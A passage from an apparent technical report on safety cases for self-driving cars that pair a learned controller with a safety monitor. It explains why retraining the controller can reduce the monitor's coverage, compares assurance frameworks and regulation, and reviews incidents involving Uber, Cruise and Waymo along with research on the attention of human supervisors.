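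A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step, and Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a set of replays in which the new vehicle crashed more often. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that all 10,000 tests used the old controller. Coverage might still be 99%, but the developer no longer has evidence for it. Reviewers will mostly find undercutting defeaters, because they rarely have the means to run the vehicle. The developer has to answer these too, without waiting for proof that the vehicle is worse.

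The fragment has several undercutting defeaters:

- The coverage tests used the old controller.
- The test team staged equal numbers of each kind of hazard, whereas the controller creates some kinds far more often than others.
- The hazard counts come from dry days, but the vehicle will also drive at night and in rain.
- Nobody counted the collisions that needless braking causes.
- The tests ran the full-size network, but the vehicle carries a compressed copy.
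- The tests contained only hazards that the team had thought of.

The compressed copy is easy to overlook because making it involves no retraining. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a road-sign detector that its developers build with one software library and install with a lighter one. The lighter library stores the network's weights less precisely, which can make the detector worse, so the developers rerun the verification on the vehicle's own hardware. For a controller, compression could also change which mistakes the monitor has to catch.

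### The same argument, rewritten

The repaired argument is about one controller and one monitor in stated driving conditions. The figures are again invented.

The main claim is that controller build 5 with monitor build 3, as installed, will have fewer than 1.5 collisions per million kilometres on the city's mapped streets, at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in any weather except snow and fog. Five claims support it:

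1. The tested builds are the installed ones. The evidence is that the files match exactly and that a sample of tests gave the same results on the vehicle's computer.
2. In 60 million kilometres of simulated driving under those conditions, the vehicle had 66 collisions. The monitor failed to prevent 54 of them, and its needless braking caused the other 12. The rate is 1.1 per million kilometres, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.35.
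3. The old release had 96 collisions over the same simulated distance. The new release had 31% fewer, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 50%.
4. The simulated traffic, weather and hazards are close enough to those in the fleet's records for these results to apply on the road.
5. The argument lapses if the developer changes either build or the driving conditions, and someone has to make it again.

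The controller created 6,000 hazardous situations in the simulation, so coverage was 99.1%, almost the same as before. The argument no longer relies on that figure, because claims 2 and 3 are based on collisions of the complete vehicle. Only claim 3 supports the word "safer". Claim 2 supports "safe enough", if someone has justified the limit of 1.5.

The fourth claim is now the weakest part. If the simulator understates the collision rate by more than about a tenth, the upper limit rises above 1.5. The 95% confidence level covers only random variation in the simulated runs, so the developer should not present it as 95% confidence in the vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how to calculate overall confidence from such separate doubts as a research topic. In many cases, they expect assessors to judge in words whether the remaining doubts are significant.

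A safety case should therefore show which doubts remain and what the developer will do about them. For this vehicle, the list might begin like this:

| Doubt | Why it is still open | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator may understate collisions | The fleet's records contain few serious hazards to compare with | Releases the update to a few vehicles first |
| The vehicle may meet hazards of unknown kinds | Nine of the 54 missed hazards were the only ones of their kind, so about one miss in six may be of a new kind | Continues the search and adds what it finds to the tests |
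| The monitor may miss more pedestrians than before | Misses involving pedestrians rose from 12 to 17, which could be chance | Stages more pedestrian hazards before release |

Some evidence against a defeater may not be enough to justify deleting it. In one example of an update, Bloomfield and colleagues keep a defeater in the diagram because they judge that the new verification results may not be strong enough to remove the doubt. They suggest hiding defeaters that no longer matter but keeping them on record. The record is useful at the next update, when a settled doubt about coverage reopens.

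### How a reviewer attacks it

A reviewer can find defeaters by writing a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion, and checking what evidence contradicts it. The reviewer could counter the flawed fragment by arguing that retraining removed the easy hazards and left the monitor with hard ones, and nothing in the fragment contradicts this. To counter the rewritten argument, the reviewer would have to explain why the old release crashed more often in the same simulated traffic, and would probably question the simulator's accuracy instead.

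Reviewers should also recalculate any figure that combines two parts. The Adelard templates include an example claim that two cameras together miss 2% of vehicles, because each camera's detector misses 15% and 0.15 × 0.15 is about 2%. The templates pair this claim with evidence that the failures are independent, and they caution in a footnote that the figure depends on weather, time of day and speed. This dependence can make the combined figure too low. For example, if each detector misses 6.25% of vehicles in clear weather and 50% in fog, and a fifth of the vehicles appear in fog, each detector still misses 15% on average. But 5.3% of vehicles are missed by both detectors, even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather.

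The templates include a table of defeaters for monitors, drawn from workshops with defence and autonomy specialists. Several bear directly on interactions:

- The monitor and the part it checks may find the same situations difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest different types of input data and separate computers, or an argument that accepts some dependence and allows for it in the confidence.
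- An overzealous monitor may make the wider system unsafe, and an insensitive one may miss hazards. The suggested remedy is to analyse the trade-off for the whole system.
- The monitor may sometimes take too long to complete its checks. If it shares a computer with the controller, a larger retrained network could slow it down, so its coverage would fall even if the hazards stayed the same.
- The monitor may become out of date as the learned part changes.

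The last of these is the closest to the unwelcome surprise. The templates list it as important but outside the scope of the monitor argument, and refer the reader to the chapter on change.

A gradual release puts two versions of the vehicle on the same streets. The templates call for processes to ensure that different versions interact safely, so a reviewer can also ask whether the developer has simulated both versions together.

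### What the frameworks require after retraining

Developers usually base a safety case on existing documents, and six are particularly relevant to a vehicle with a learned controller and a monitor. ISO 21448 is the international standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without a component failure, such as when a sensor works poorly in low sun. UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. The University of York's SACE guidance covers the whole autonomous system, and its AMLAS method, which Paterson and colleagues describe, covers one learned component. The other two are Adelard's templates and ASTM F3269, an aviation practice for keeping a complex function within safe bounds in flight.

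| Framework | Relevant parts | Must the developer reassess an unchanged monitor after retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Clause 11 on unknown scenarios, Clause 13 on operation | Unclear from public material. ISO sells the full text. |
| UL 4600 | Section 6 on risk assessment, Section 16 on safety performance indicators | By implication, since the safety case has to remain valid as the product changes. UL lets registered users read the text online. |
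| SACE | Activity 16 on run-time monitoring, Activities 19 and 20 on hazardous failures | By implication before release, if the retraining is meant to remove a hazard. Work after release is out of scope. |
| AMLAS | Stage 6 on deployment | No. The developer reassesses the learned component, and tests of the whole system are out of scope. |
| Adelard templates | Monitor defeaters, chapter on adaptation | Partly. An impact assessment has to consider whether the monitor needs additional protections. |
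| ASTM F3269 | The whole practice | Unclear from public material. ASTM sells the text. |

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to shrink the share that is both unknown and hazardous. The sorting is valid only for one version of the vehicle. After retraining, a scenario that the team tested and found safe may become hazardous, and the team will not know until it tests the scenario again.

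SACE does more than the other public documents to connect a monitor with the hazards it is meant to handle. Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to define the monitor's limits with reference to the hazardous scenarios, and consider this one of the hardest parts of using a monitor. If the developer changes the design to remove a hazardous failure, Activity 20 requires them to repeat Activity 19, the analysis used to find such failures. Retraining a controller to fix a known weakness would reasonably count as such a change.

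Two features of SACE weaken this protection. SACE allows the monitor to use the same inputs as the part it checks, provided it is otherwise independent, so both could miss the same pedestrian. Also, the standard claim in SACE's argument pattern is only that the monitor "helps ensure" that the vehicle meets its safety requirements, which is true whether the monitor prevents 60% of crashes or 75%. To detect an unwelcome surprise, the developer has to replace "helps" with a number for the current pair. SACE's top claim also covers the system's entire operational life, but its activities end at deployment, so a developer needs another source for the part of the argument about later updates.

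AMLAS does cover later updates. Paterson and colleagues apply its deployment stage again whenever the developer installs a new version of the component. The developer keeps a log of the assumptions behind the component, checks them against the real hardware and software, and tests the component once it is connected to the rest of the system. A controller that makes the vehicle less safe could still pass, because these checks assess whether the component meets the requirements that the system's designers gave it. C5, the better-trained controller in the simulated-car experiment, might have passed because of its lower crash rate. To catch the problem, the designers would have to add a requirement about the kinds of hazard the controller may leave to the monitor. For example, they might limit the number of hazards per million kilometres in which a pedestrian appears too late for the monitor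 to brake.

Adelard's templates have a similar weakness. After retraining, Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that the new algorithm performs as well as the old one, a test that C5 would also pass. They suggest using a monitor when changes come too often for the normal process or when a learned sensor has deteriorated. That is sensible if the monitor works equally well with every version, but if its coverage varies between versions, frequent changes make its protection uncertain.

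The templates are stricter about monitors that intervene when a confidence score is low, where the network learns to produce that score along with its answers. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that any change to the network requires a new threshold for the score, which may be impractical for some applications. An alternative is to alter the input slightly many times and see how often the network's answer stays the same. This doesn't require knowledge of the network's internals, so it suits systems that change often. However, a network can be consistently wrong, so after each update the developer may still need evidence that a steady answer is usually correct.

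In the aircraft practice, a monitor watches a complex function that nobody fully trusts and hands control to a simpler recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. If recovery is possible from every state the monitor allows, the complex function's behaviour does not matter, so retraining it cannot lower the coverage and no reassessment is needed. This is plausible for an aircraft that has to stay inside a block of empty airspace. It is much less plausible for a car in a busy street, where a pedestrian can step out in front of a vehicle that was well within its limits a moment before. How often this happens depends partly on how fast the controller drives past parked vans, so the controller's behaviour still matters.

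### Assured guards or argued uncertainty

The frameworks leave open how much trust a safety case should place in the learned controller. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have both worked on critical software for decades, would place very little. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), they argue for layers of simpler protection around the learned parts. Their reason, given in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), is that nobody can analyse how a large network works, and testing can reach only a fraction of the situations it will meet.

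Bloomfield and Rushby's basic protection is a guard, which this report calls a safety monitor. The simplest guard is an emergency brake that uses radar and a conventional program. Engineers can provide strong assurance for it within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. They acknowledge that such a guard may brake needlessly or too hard, may cause a rear-end collision, and does nothing about hazards outside those conditions.

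They therefore propose an intermediate layer, also learned but different from the main system. Suppose the main system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. At close range the emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car violently, but the intermediate system detects a possible hazard earlier and changes lanes as a precaution. The safety case has to prove only that this layer reduces the demands on the emergency brake, not that it keeps the car safe. For other conditions they suggest additional emergency systems and a selector, probably learned, that selects which should be active.

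Guards of this kind would limit the damage from a bad update, but unexpected failures could still occur. Even a "possibly perfect" monitor protects only against the hazards it covers, and retraining can move hazards outside that coverage.

The claim about the intermediate layer needs particular care because fewer demands on the emergency brake do not necessarily mean fewer accidents, for the same reason that fewer hazards from a controller do not. A car that changes lanes to avoid a box may hit a motorcyclist alongside, and a brake designed for forward collisions would not prevent that. The selector could also switch off a guard that retraining the controller has just made necessary.

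Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this. They want engineers to develop all the layers as a whole, and they consider it difficult to show how much different components help in any particular case. Their longer report adds that a guard's coverage needs careful justification and that it is infeasible to validate that the layers fail independently. A developer who follows all of this advice would have to reassess the layers together after retraining. A developer who concludes only that an assured guard makes the learned part's behaviour unimportant would repeat the mistake in the flawed fragment.

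The safety researchers Simon Burton and John McDermid think some uncertainty remains in automated driving whatever the design, because streets are complex and change over time, and no specification captures everything a vehicle should do. The safety case should state this uncertainty, argue that it is acceptable and change as knowledge improves. McDermid also co-wrote SACE, which puts the idea into practice. It marks points in the argument where the developer has to justify confidence in something, such as the completeness of the hazard list, separately from the claim that the vehicle handles those hazards.

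A safety case may need revising after a system is deployed. Paterson and colleagues describe software that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, which clinicians were using while trials continued. Deployment revealed that the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and tests of diagnostic accuracy would not have revealed it. The team went back to the original hazard analysis.

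This approach can easily accommodate an unwelcome surprise, because coverage is an uncertain claim with a stated basis, and retraining removes part of that basis. But admitting uncertainty in the argument can also lead developers to accept too much of it. Recording that coverage is uncertain doesn't make road users safer if the developer releases the update anyway. Revising the safety case also takes time. A developer that updates its fleet monthly may replace a version before learning enough from it to correct its safety case, and much of what it learns will then apply to a controller that is no longer in use.

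The two positions overlap considerably. Bloomfield also led the work on Adelard's templates, which built the argument around doubts, and SACE includes monitors among its design measures. They differ most over hazards that no simple guard can handle, such as a controller that misjudges whether an oncoming car will give way. For these, Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning leads to narrower driving conditions or a better-founded guard, while Burton and McDermid's allows the learned part's own performance as evidence if the doubt is stated.

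Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument for hazards a guard can handle, because a short braking program offers protection that doesn't depend on understanding the network. How much protection it offers with a particular controller still has to be measured. Burton and McDermid recommend stating such a claim with an explicit margin of doubt and setting an occasion for revising it. The safety case should do both, and the claim should be reviewed each time the controller is retrained, before the new version is released.

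In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge governments to require or encourage external monitoring, diversity and fail-safe mechanisms, especially in high-risk uses. They also call for learned checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check. A law that required only a monitor would do little about unwelcome surprises, because the simulated car had a monitor throughout. A more reliable checker would not be enough either if engineers measured its reliability separately from the driver's.

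### A worked example from 2026

Newer driving systems add another kind of interaction because passengers can give them instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions and explanations. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable arguments for such systems and applies them to SimLingo, one of the two driving systems that Sahu and colleagues tested on hazardous routes.

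Their method, RAISE, starts with a conventional hazard analysis. For SimLingo, they list nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing, and ask what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each. For example, an instruction to reverse could make the car hit a pedestrian behind it. They also add "safe events", which describe what should happen when an instruction is harmless. The developer then uses one pattern to argue that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts suitable ones. In each, the developer fills in the details, breaks the claims down by driving situation and attaches evidence to the lowest-level claims.

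The two patterns, accepting a dangerous instruction and refusing a safe one, are like a safety monitor's two errors, missing a hazard and braking unnecessarily. Yu and colleagues address both, so a car can't satisfy their safety case by refusing every instruction. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation, so their breakdown by situation also makes it harder for a good average to hide poor performance in particular situations.

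The patterns do not address a controller and monitor as a pair, and the published procedure has no step for a separate monitor. In SimLingo, the same learned system drives the car and rejects instructions. The procedure also has no step for renewing the argument after retraining. Retraining SimLingo to drive better could change which instructions it refuses, so a developer would have to test both abilities again. Planned extensions to the method cover ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicts between types of input, and changing driving situations.

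Their example also shows how a reviewer can use outside evidence. The top claim in the SimLingo case is that the system is safe enough to use within the CARLA simulator. Sahu and colleagues simulated 100 routes, and SimLingo had collisions on 45 of them. Those collisions are a rebutting defeater for any version of the claim that covers such routes. The developer would have to exclude such routes from the stated driving conditions, improve the system or add protection. If the developer adds a separate emergency brake, the argument needs a new branch about how that brake performs with this version of SimLingo.

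Yu and colleagues present the work as an early proposal with a single case study. It is therefore stronger evidence that someone can write such an argument than that the argument identifies unsafe systems.

### What regulators required by late 2026

The new United Nations rules on automated driving make the safety case part of vehicle approval in the countries that apply them. They were not due to take effect until January 2027, so at the end of 2026 few manufacturers had experience of how strictly authorities would assess one.

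A separate UN regulation, No. 156, already governs software updates. Manufacturers need a process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authority has approved, and if it does, they must return to the authority before releasing it. They also need a process for identifying how the updated system and the vehicle's other systems depend on each other. A monitor whose coverage depends on the controller clearly has such a dependency. But the manufacturer makes the first assessment, so a company that considers the monitor unaffected because its code hasn't changed may never raise the issue with the authority. An authority that audits the process can ask to see how the company assessed the monitor the last few times it retrained the controller.

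Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a legal test of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and lawfully. The government must publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. A company takes responsibility for each authorised vehicle and must ensure that it keeps passing the test, including after a software update. Because this duty concerns the vehicle, a company could not meet it by showing only that its controller had improved. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including what evidence a company must submit, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

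Under US federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. They do not need approval before selling a vehicle or updating its software, and the certification does not involve a safety case. NHTSA collects crash reports and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would examine participating companies' safety cases. Under the existing system, NHTSA is likely to learn of an unexpected interaction failure only from crashes.

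States decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads, and their requirements vary. California reviews the safety case as part of a permit application. Texas introduced state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026 and relies mainly on written statements from the company, for instance that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails.

A permit can remain valid through many software releases, so a reviewer in California should ask which builds of the controller and monitor the safety case covers, and what the company will do before it replaces either one. If the company plans only to test the controller on its own, the reviewer can ask for the complete vehicle's collision rate before and after the last update.

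## Checking for interaction failures in vehicles on the road

Once a retrained vehicle is in service, its operator can compare the rates in the safety case with those observed on the road. Deaths are too rare to be much use for this, so the operator has to track more frequent, less harmful events: the monitor's interventions, the hazards it misses, its false alarms and the car's requests for human help.

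### What to record and how to read it

Each record should give the versions of the controller and the monitor, the hazard class and the driving conditions, along with the sensor data from before and after the event. The operator needs a record of:

- every intervention by the monitor,
- every crash, and every near miss in which the monitor did nothing or acted too late,
- every call to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who answers the car's questions, including the waiting time and whether the answer was right.

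When the monitor intervenes, it changes what happens next, so the recording alone doesn't show whether the car would have crashed. Engineers can rerun the scene in simulation with the monitor off, and count the intervention as a rescue if the simulated car crashes and as a false alarm if it doesn't. They have to guess how other road users would have moved, so some cases will remain doubtful and need to be counted separately.

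Near misses matter because a hazard that the monitor overlooks can still end without a crash, for example if a cyclist swerves. If H is the hazard rate and C is the monitor's overall coverage, rescues occur at a rate of H × C and misses at a rate of H × (1 − C). A fall in rescues can mean that the controller creates fewer hazards, that the monitor catches a smaller share of them, or both, and the misses help show which. If hazards halve and coverage stays the same, rescues and misses both halve. If rescues fall while misses hold steady or rise, coverage has fallen.

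In the following invented example, a fleet drives 5 million kilometres with each of two releases. The monitor is the same in both.

| | Old release: rescues | Old release: misses | New release: rescues | New release: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 180 | 4 | 60 | 1 |
| Pedestrian from the side | 40 | 8 | 36 | 18 |
| Total | 220 | 12 | 96 | 19 |

The monitor missed 17% of the new controller's hazards, compared with 5% of the old one's. A manager who saw only the rescues would not know this and would report that the monitor had to step in 56% less often. The rise in the number of misses from 12 to 19 could be chance, but a change this large in the share missed would very rarely happen by chance. The change in the hazard mix explains only part of the increase in that share, because the monitor would have missed about 9% if it had performed as before within each class of hazard.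 Engineers should therefore check the pedestrian recordings for something else that has changed, such as the speed at which the car passes parked vans.

The other figures are ambiguous too. More false alarms could mean that the controller now drives closer to obstacles it would have avoided safely. Fewer calls for remote help could mean that the car needs less help, or that it no longer detects when it needs help. Koopman considers the second possibility serious because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations their training did not cover.

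The count of misses is the least reliable of these figures, because it includes only the misses the operator finds. If the software that searches for near misses uses the same sensors as the monitor, both may overlook the same pedestrian. Complaints, police citations and other people's cameras provide a check. Suppose these outside sources reveal ten misses with the new release, and the fleet's own log contains only six of them. The log then captures about 60% of misses, so the 19 in the table imply a total of about 32. With only ten cases, that total is a rough estimate, and it will be too low if outsiders mostly notice the same events as the fleet.

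The operator should also decide in advance what will trigger an investigation. If a hazard class normally produces two misses a month, chance alone would produce six or more in about 1.7% of months. An operator who watched 20 such classes and investigated every count of six or more would have a false alarm about once every three months, which is manageable.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, Uber's own software and the operator in the driver's seat could each have prevented the collision or made it less severe. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had deactivated Volvo's system, that Uber's software held back its own braking, and that the operator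 was looking down.

Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, and it never predicted the path correctly.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during this delay, but the car gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely without exceeding a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes need 1.4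 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, longer than the 1.2 seconds between recognition and impact. If the software could not avoid a collision within these limits, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

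The safeguards interacted because each depended on another one working. Uber's software relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and the operator had stopped watching it. The factory system could have compensated for both. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

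Uber could have foreseen most of this. People often cross roads away from crossings, and engineers had known for decades that operators of automated systems stop paying attention. The company had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings, and it had removed the second operator from its cars. Checking where operators were looking would have revealed the problem without a crash. Uber later restored the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and let Volvo's braking system work alongside its own.

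Before the crash, Uber had disabled one safeguard and restricted another, and the NTSB's findings do not compare the operator's performance before and after a software update, so the crash is not an example of an unwelcome surprise.

### Cruise's pullover in San Francisco, 2023

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a more complicated case from two investigation reports commissioned by the robotaxi company Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

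The pullover was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. The car's collision detector had wrongly reported a side impact, and moving out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side impact. The car's body had largely hidden the pedestrian from its lidar, which contributed to the mistake. Remote assistants connected when the car was already moving. The car stopped early only because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

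The car therefore acted on a wrong diagnosis, making a manoeuvre that would have been safe if the diagnosis had been right, and the human check came too late. The software also did not account for interactions between other road users. Almost five seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, the software predicted that her path and the Nissan's could meet, but it did not consider that the two might collide.

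Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through that first collision. The exact sequence was improbable, but to prevent the dragging, a developer only had to foresee that someone might be under the car after a crash. A table of the kind the SACE guidance recommends would include a row that combines a person under the car, a reported side impact, and a choice between staying stopped and pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote assistant's permission to move.

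The crash provides no evidence about retraining. It also doesn't show that pulling over after a collision does more harm than good, because nobody can judge that without counting how often pulling over has prevented a second crash.

The Cruise incident shows that records need to reach the right people quickly. According to Koopman, the remote assistants seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

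In both Tempe and San Francisco, the software had detected the person and then lost or ignored some of the information it had about her. Something similar happened to a Waymo robotaxi in May 2026. According to the company's recall filing, as summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped for a police officer's hand signal, then moved forward into a collision after passing traffic briefly hid the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles recalled at 4,488. An operator could count how often a person near the car disappears from the software's record before they could have left. Most of these events will be harmless, so they should be frequent enough to compare from one release to the next.

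### Waymo and school buses

The public case closest to an unwelcome surprise happened in autumn 2025, when some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past it too early, without a collision. In the United States, drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account of the cause. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions sometimes led the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, so the car drove on. This behaviour did not appear before that release.

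An update to one part had therefore made an existing part act at the wrong time. Engineers could have foreseen by analysis that a rule against obstructing buses might conflict with a rule to stay stopped for them. But tests of earlier releases would not have revealed the problem, so the developer would have had to repeat its staged tests with stopped school buses on the new release.

Road monitoring found the behaviour fairly quickly. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known event happened on 22 September. Field monitoring detected that event, but Waymo only later linked it to this behaviour. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo passing a school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed such events becoming more frequent and traced the cause. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished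 on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The fix stops the software from prioritising avoiding obstruction over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, and in December it decided to file a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

The filing shows that a change to a prediction method can make an unchanged function unsafe in a real fleet. It is not evidence that retraining lowered a monitor's coverage, because it does not describe a separate safety monitor that missed the hazard. It also does not state whether the new prediction method was better overall.

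Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the fix, at least once for a different reason. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

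Here the car had stopped correctly, but a remote assistant mistakenly overruled it. A log that recorded only "passed a school bus" would group this incident with those of the previous autumn and make it look as if the software fix had failed. The operator needs to record the cause as well as the outcome, because software faults and remote assistants' mistakes need different fixes.

Some later incidents may still reflect a flaw in the fix. In November 2026 the regulator began a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Koopman warns that retraining aimed at a particular failure may not cure it. He suspects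 that a cure is harder with end-to-end learning, though he calls this speculation.

A recall over motorway roadworks had a partly similar cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars entered construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. On 18 May 2026, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted motorway driving, then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when detection was uncertain. Motorway trips resumed on 25 June, but eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a further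 recall. The operator therefore has to keep monitoring a hazard class after fixing it, preferably against a target set before the fix.

### When many cars need help at once

An indicator for a single car can stay normal while a problem develops across the fleet. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

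The cars interacted through the remote assistants they all shared. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, about 17 questions arrive per minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, 100 questions arrive per minute and the queue at first grows by 60 cars a minute, many of them probably at junctions. A surge like this would barely change the average waiting time over a month, so the operator should also record the longest waits and the largest number of simultaneous calls, and test the service with a simulated surge.

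Robotaxis also blocked one another during the power cut. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car separately. Power cuts are foreseeable, and the confirmation checks had worked in smaller ones, but Waymo had not prepared for one on this scale. It responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce calls, but it also removes some human checks, so the operator would need to watch for mistakes at dark signals as well.

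Collision statistics leave out most harm from interaction failures. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of automated vehicles that caused problems by stopping. In one, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away. They argue that a safe stop, as developers usually define it, assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Their list comes from news reports and official complaints, so it cannot show how often such stops happen. An operator could measure the problem by recording how long its vehicles block a lane, a junction or an emergency crew.

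### People as safety monitors

Test operators, remote assistants and drivers who supervise their own cars all act as safety monitors. Their coverage can change even if their instructions and equipment stay the same. If the automation improves, they have less to do and may pay less attention.

The break-even formula shows how much less attentive an operator can become before an update that reduces hazards makes the car less safe. Suppose a test car creates 100 hazardous situations per million kilometres and its operator keeps 90 of them from becoming accidents. If an update cuts the hazardous situations to 40, the operator's coverage can fall from 90% to 75% before the car becomes less safe than it was. If coverage falls to 70%, accidents rise from 10 to 12 per million kilometres.

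Laboratory evidence that reliable automation weakens supervision goes back several decades. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and watch an automated system that was supposed to correct engine faults. People noticed about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to monitor the automation detected failures very well in both conditions. The study therefore supports a link between constant reliability and poor supervision, but mainly when people have other tasks. It also did not test whether supervision gets worse when a better system replaces an older one.

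Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to respond to a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, after which the car failed to react to a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path. The experimenters had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks only gaze would have missed this, so attention records need to be combined with response times.

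Attention can also decline over weeks. In *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) recorded 20 volunteers, who each drove one of two cars. After a month, those whose car could both keep its lane and hold its distance were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone. This is direct evidence from real roads that drivers became less attentive as they got used to the system, but the group was small, and the cars' software did not improve during the month.

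The main evidence that drivers do stay vigilant comes from Tesla owners. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) recorded 21 cars that drove about 112,000 miles with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. They studied nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and concluded that the drivers had remained fairly vigilant and took over when the situation became difficult. However, Autopilot needed help often at that time, which may have kept drivers alert. The study cannot show whether they would stay as vigilant with a system that needed help once a year, and 21 cars are too few to reveal rare failures to respond.

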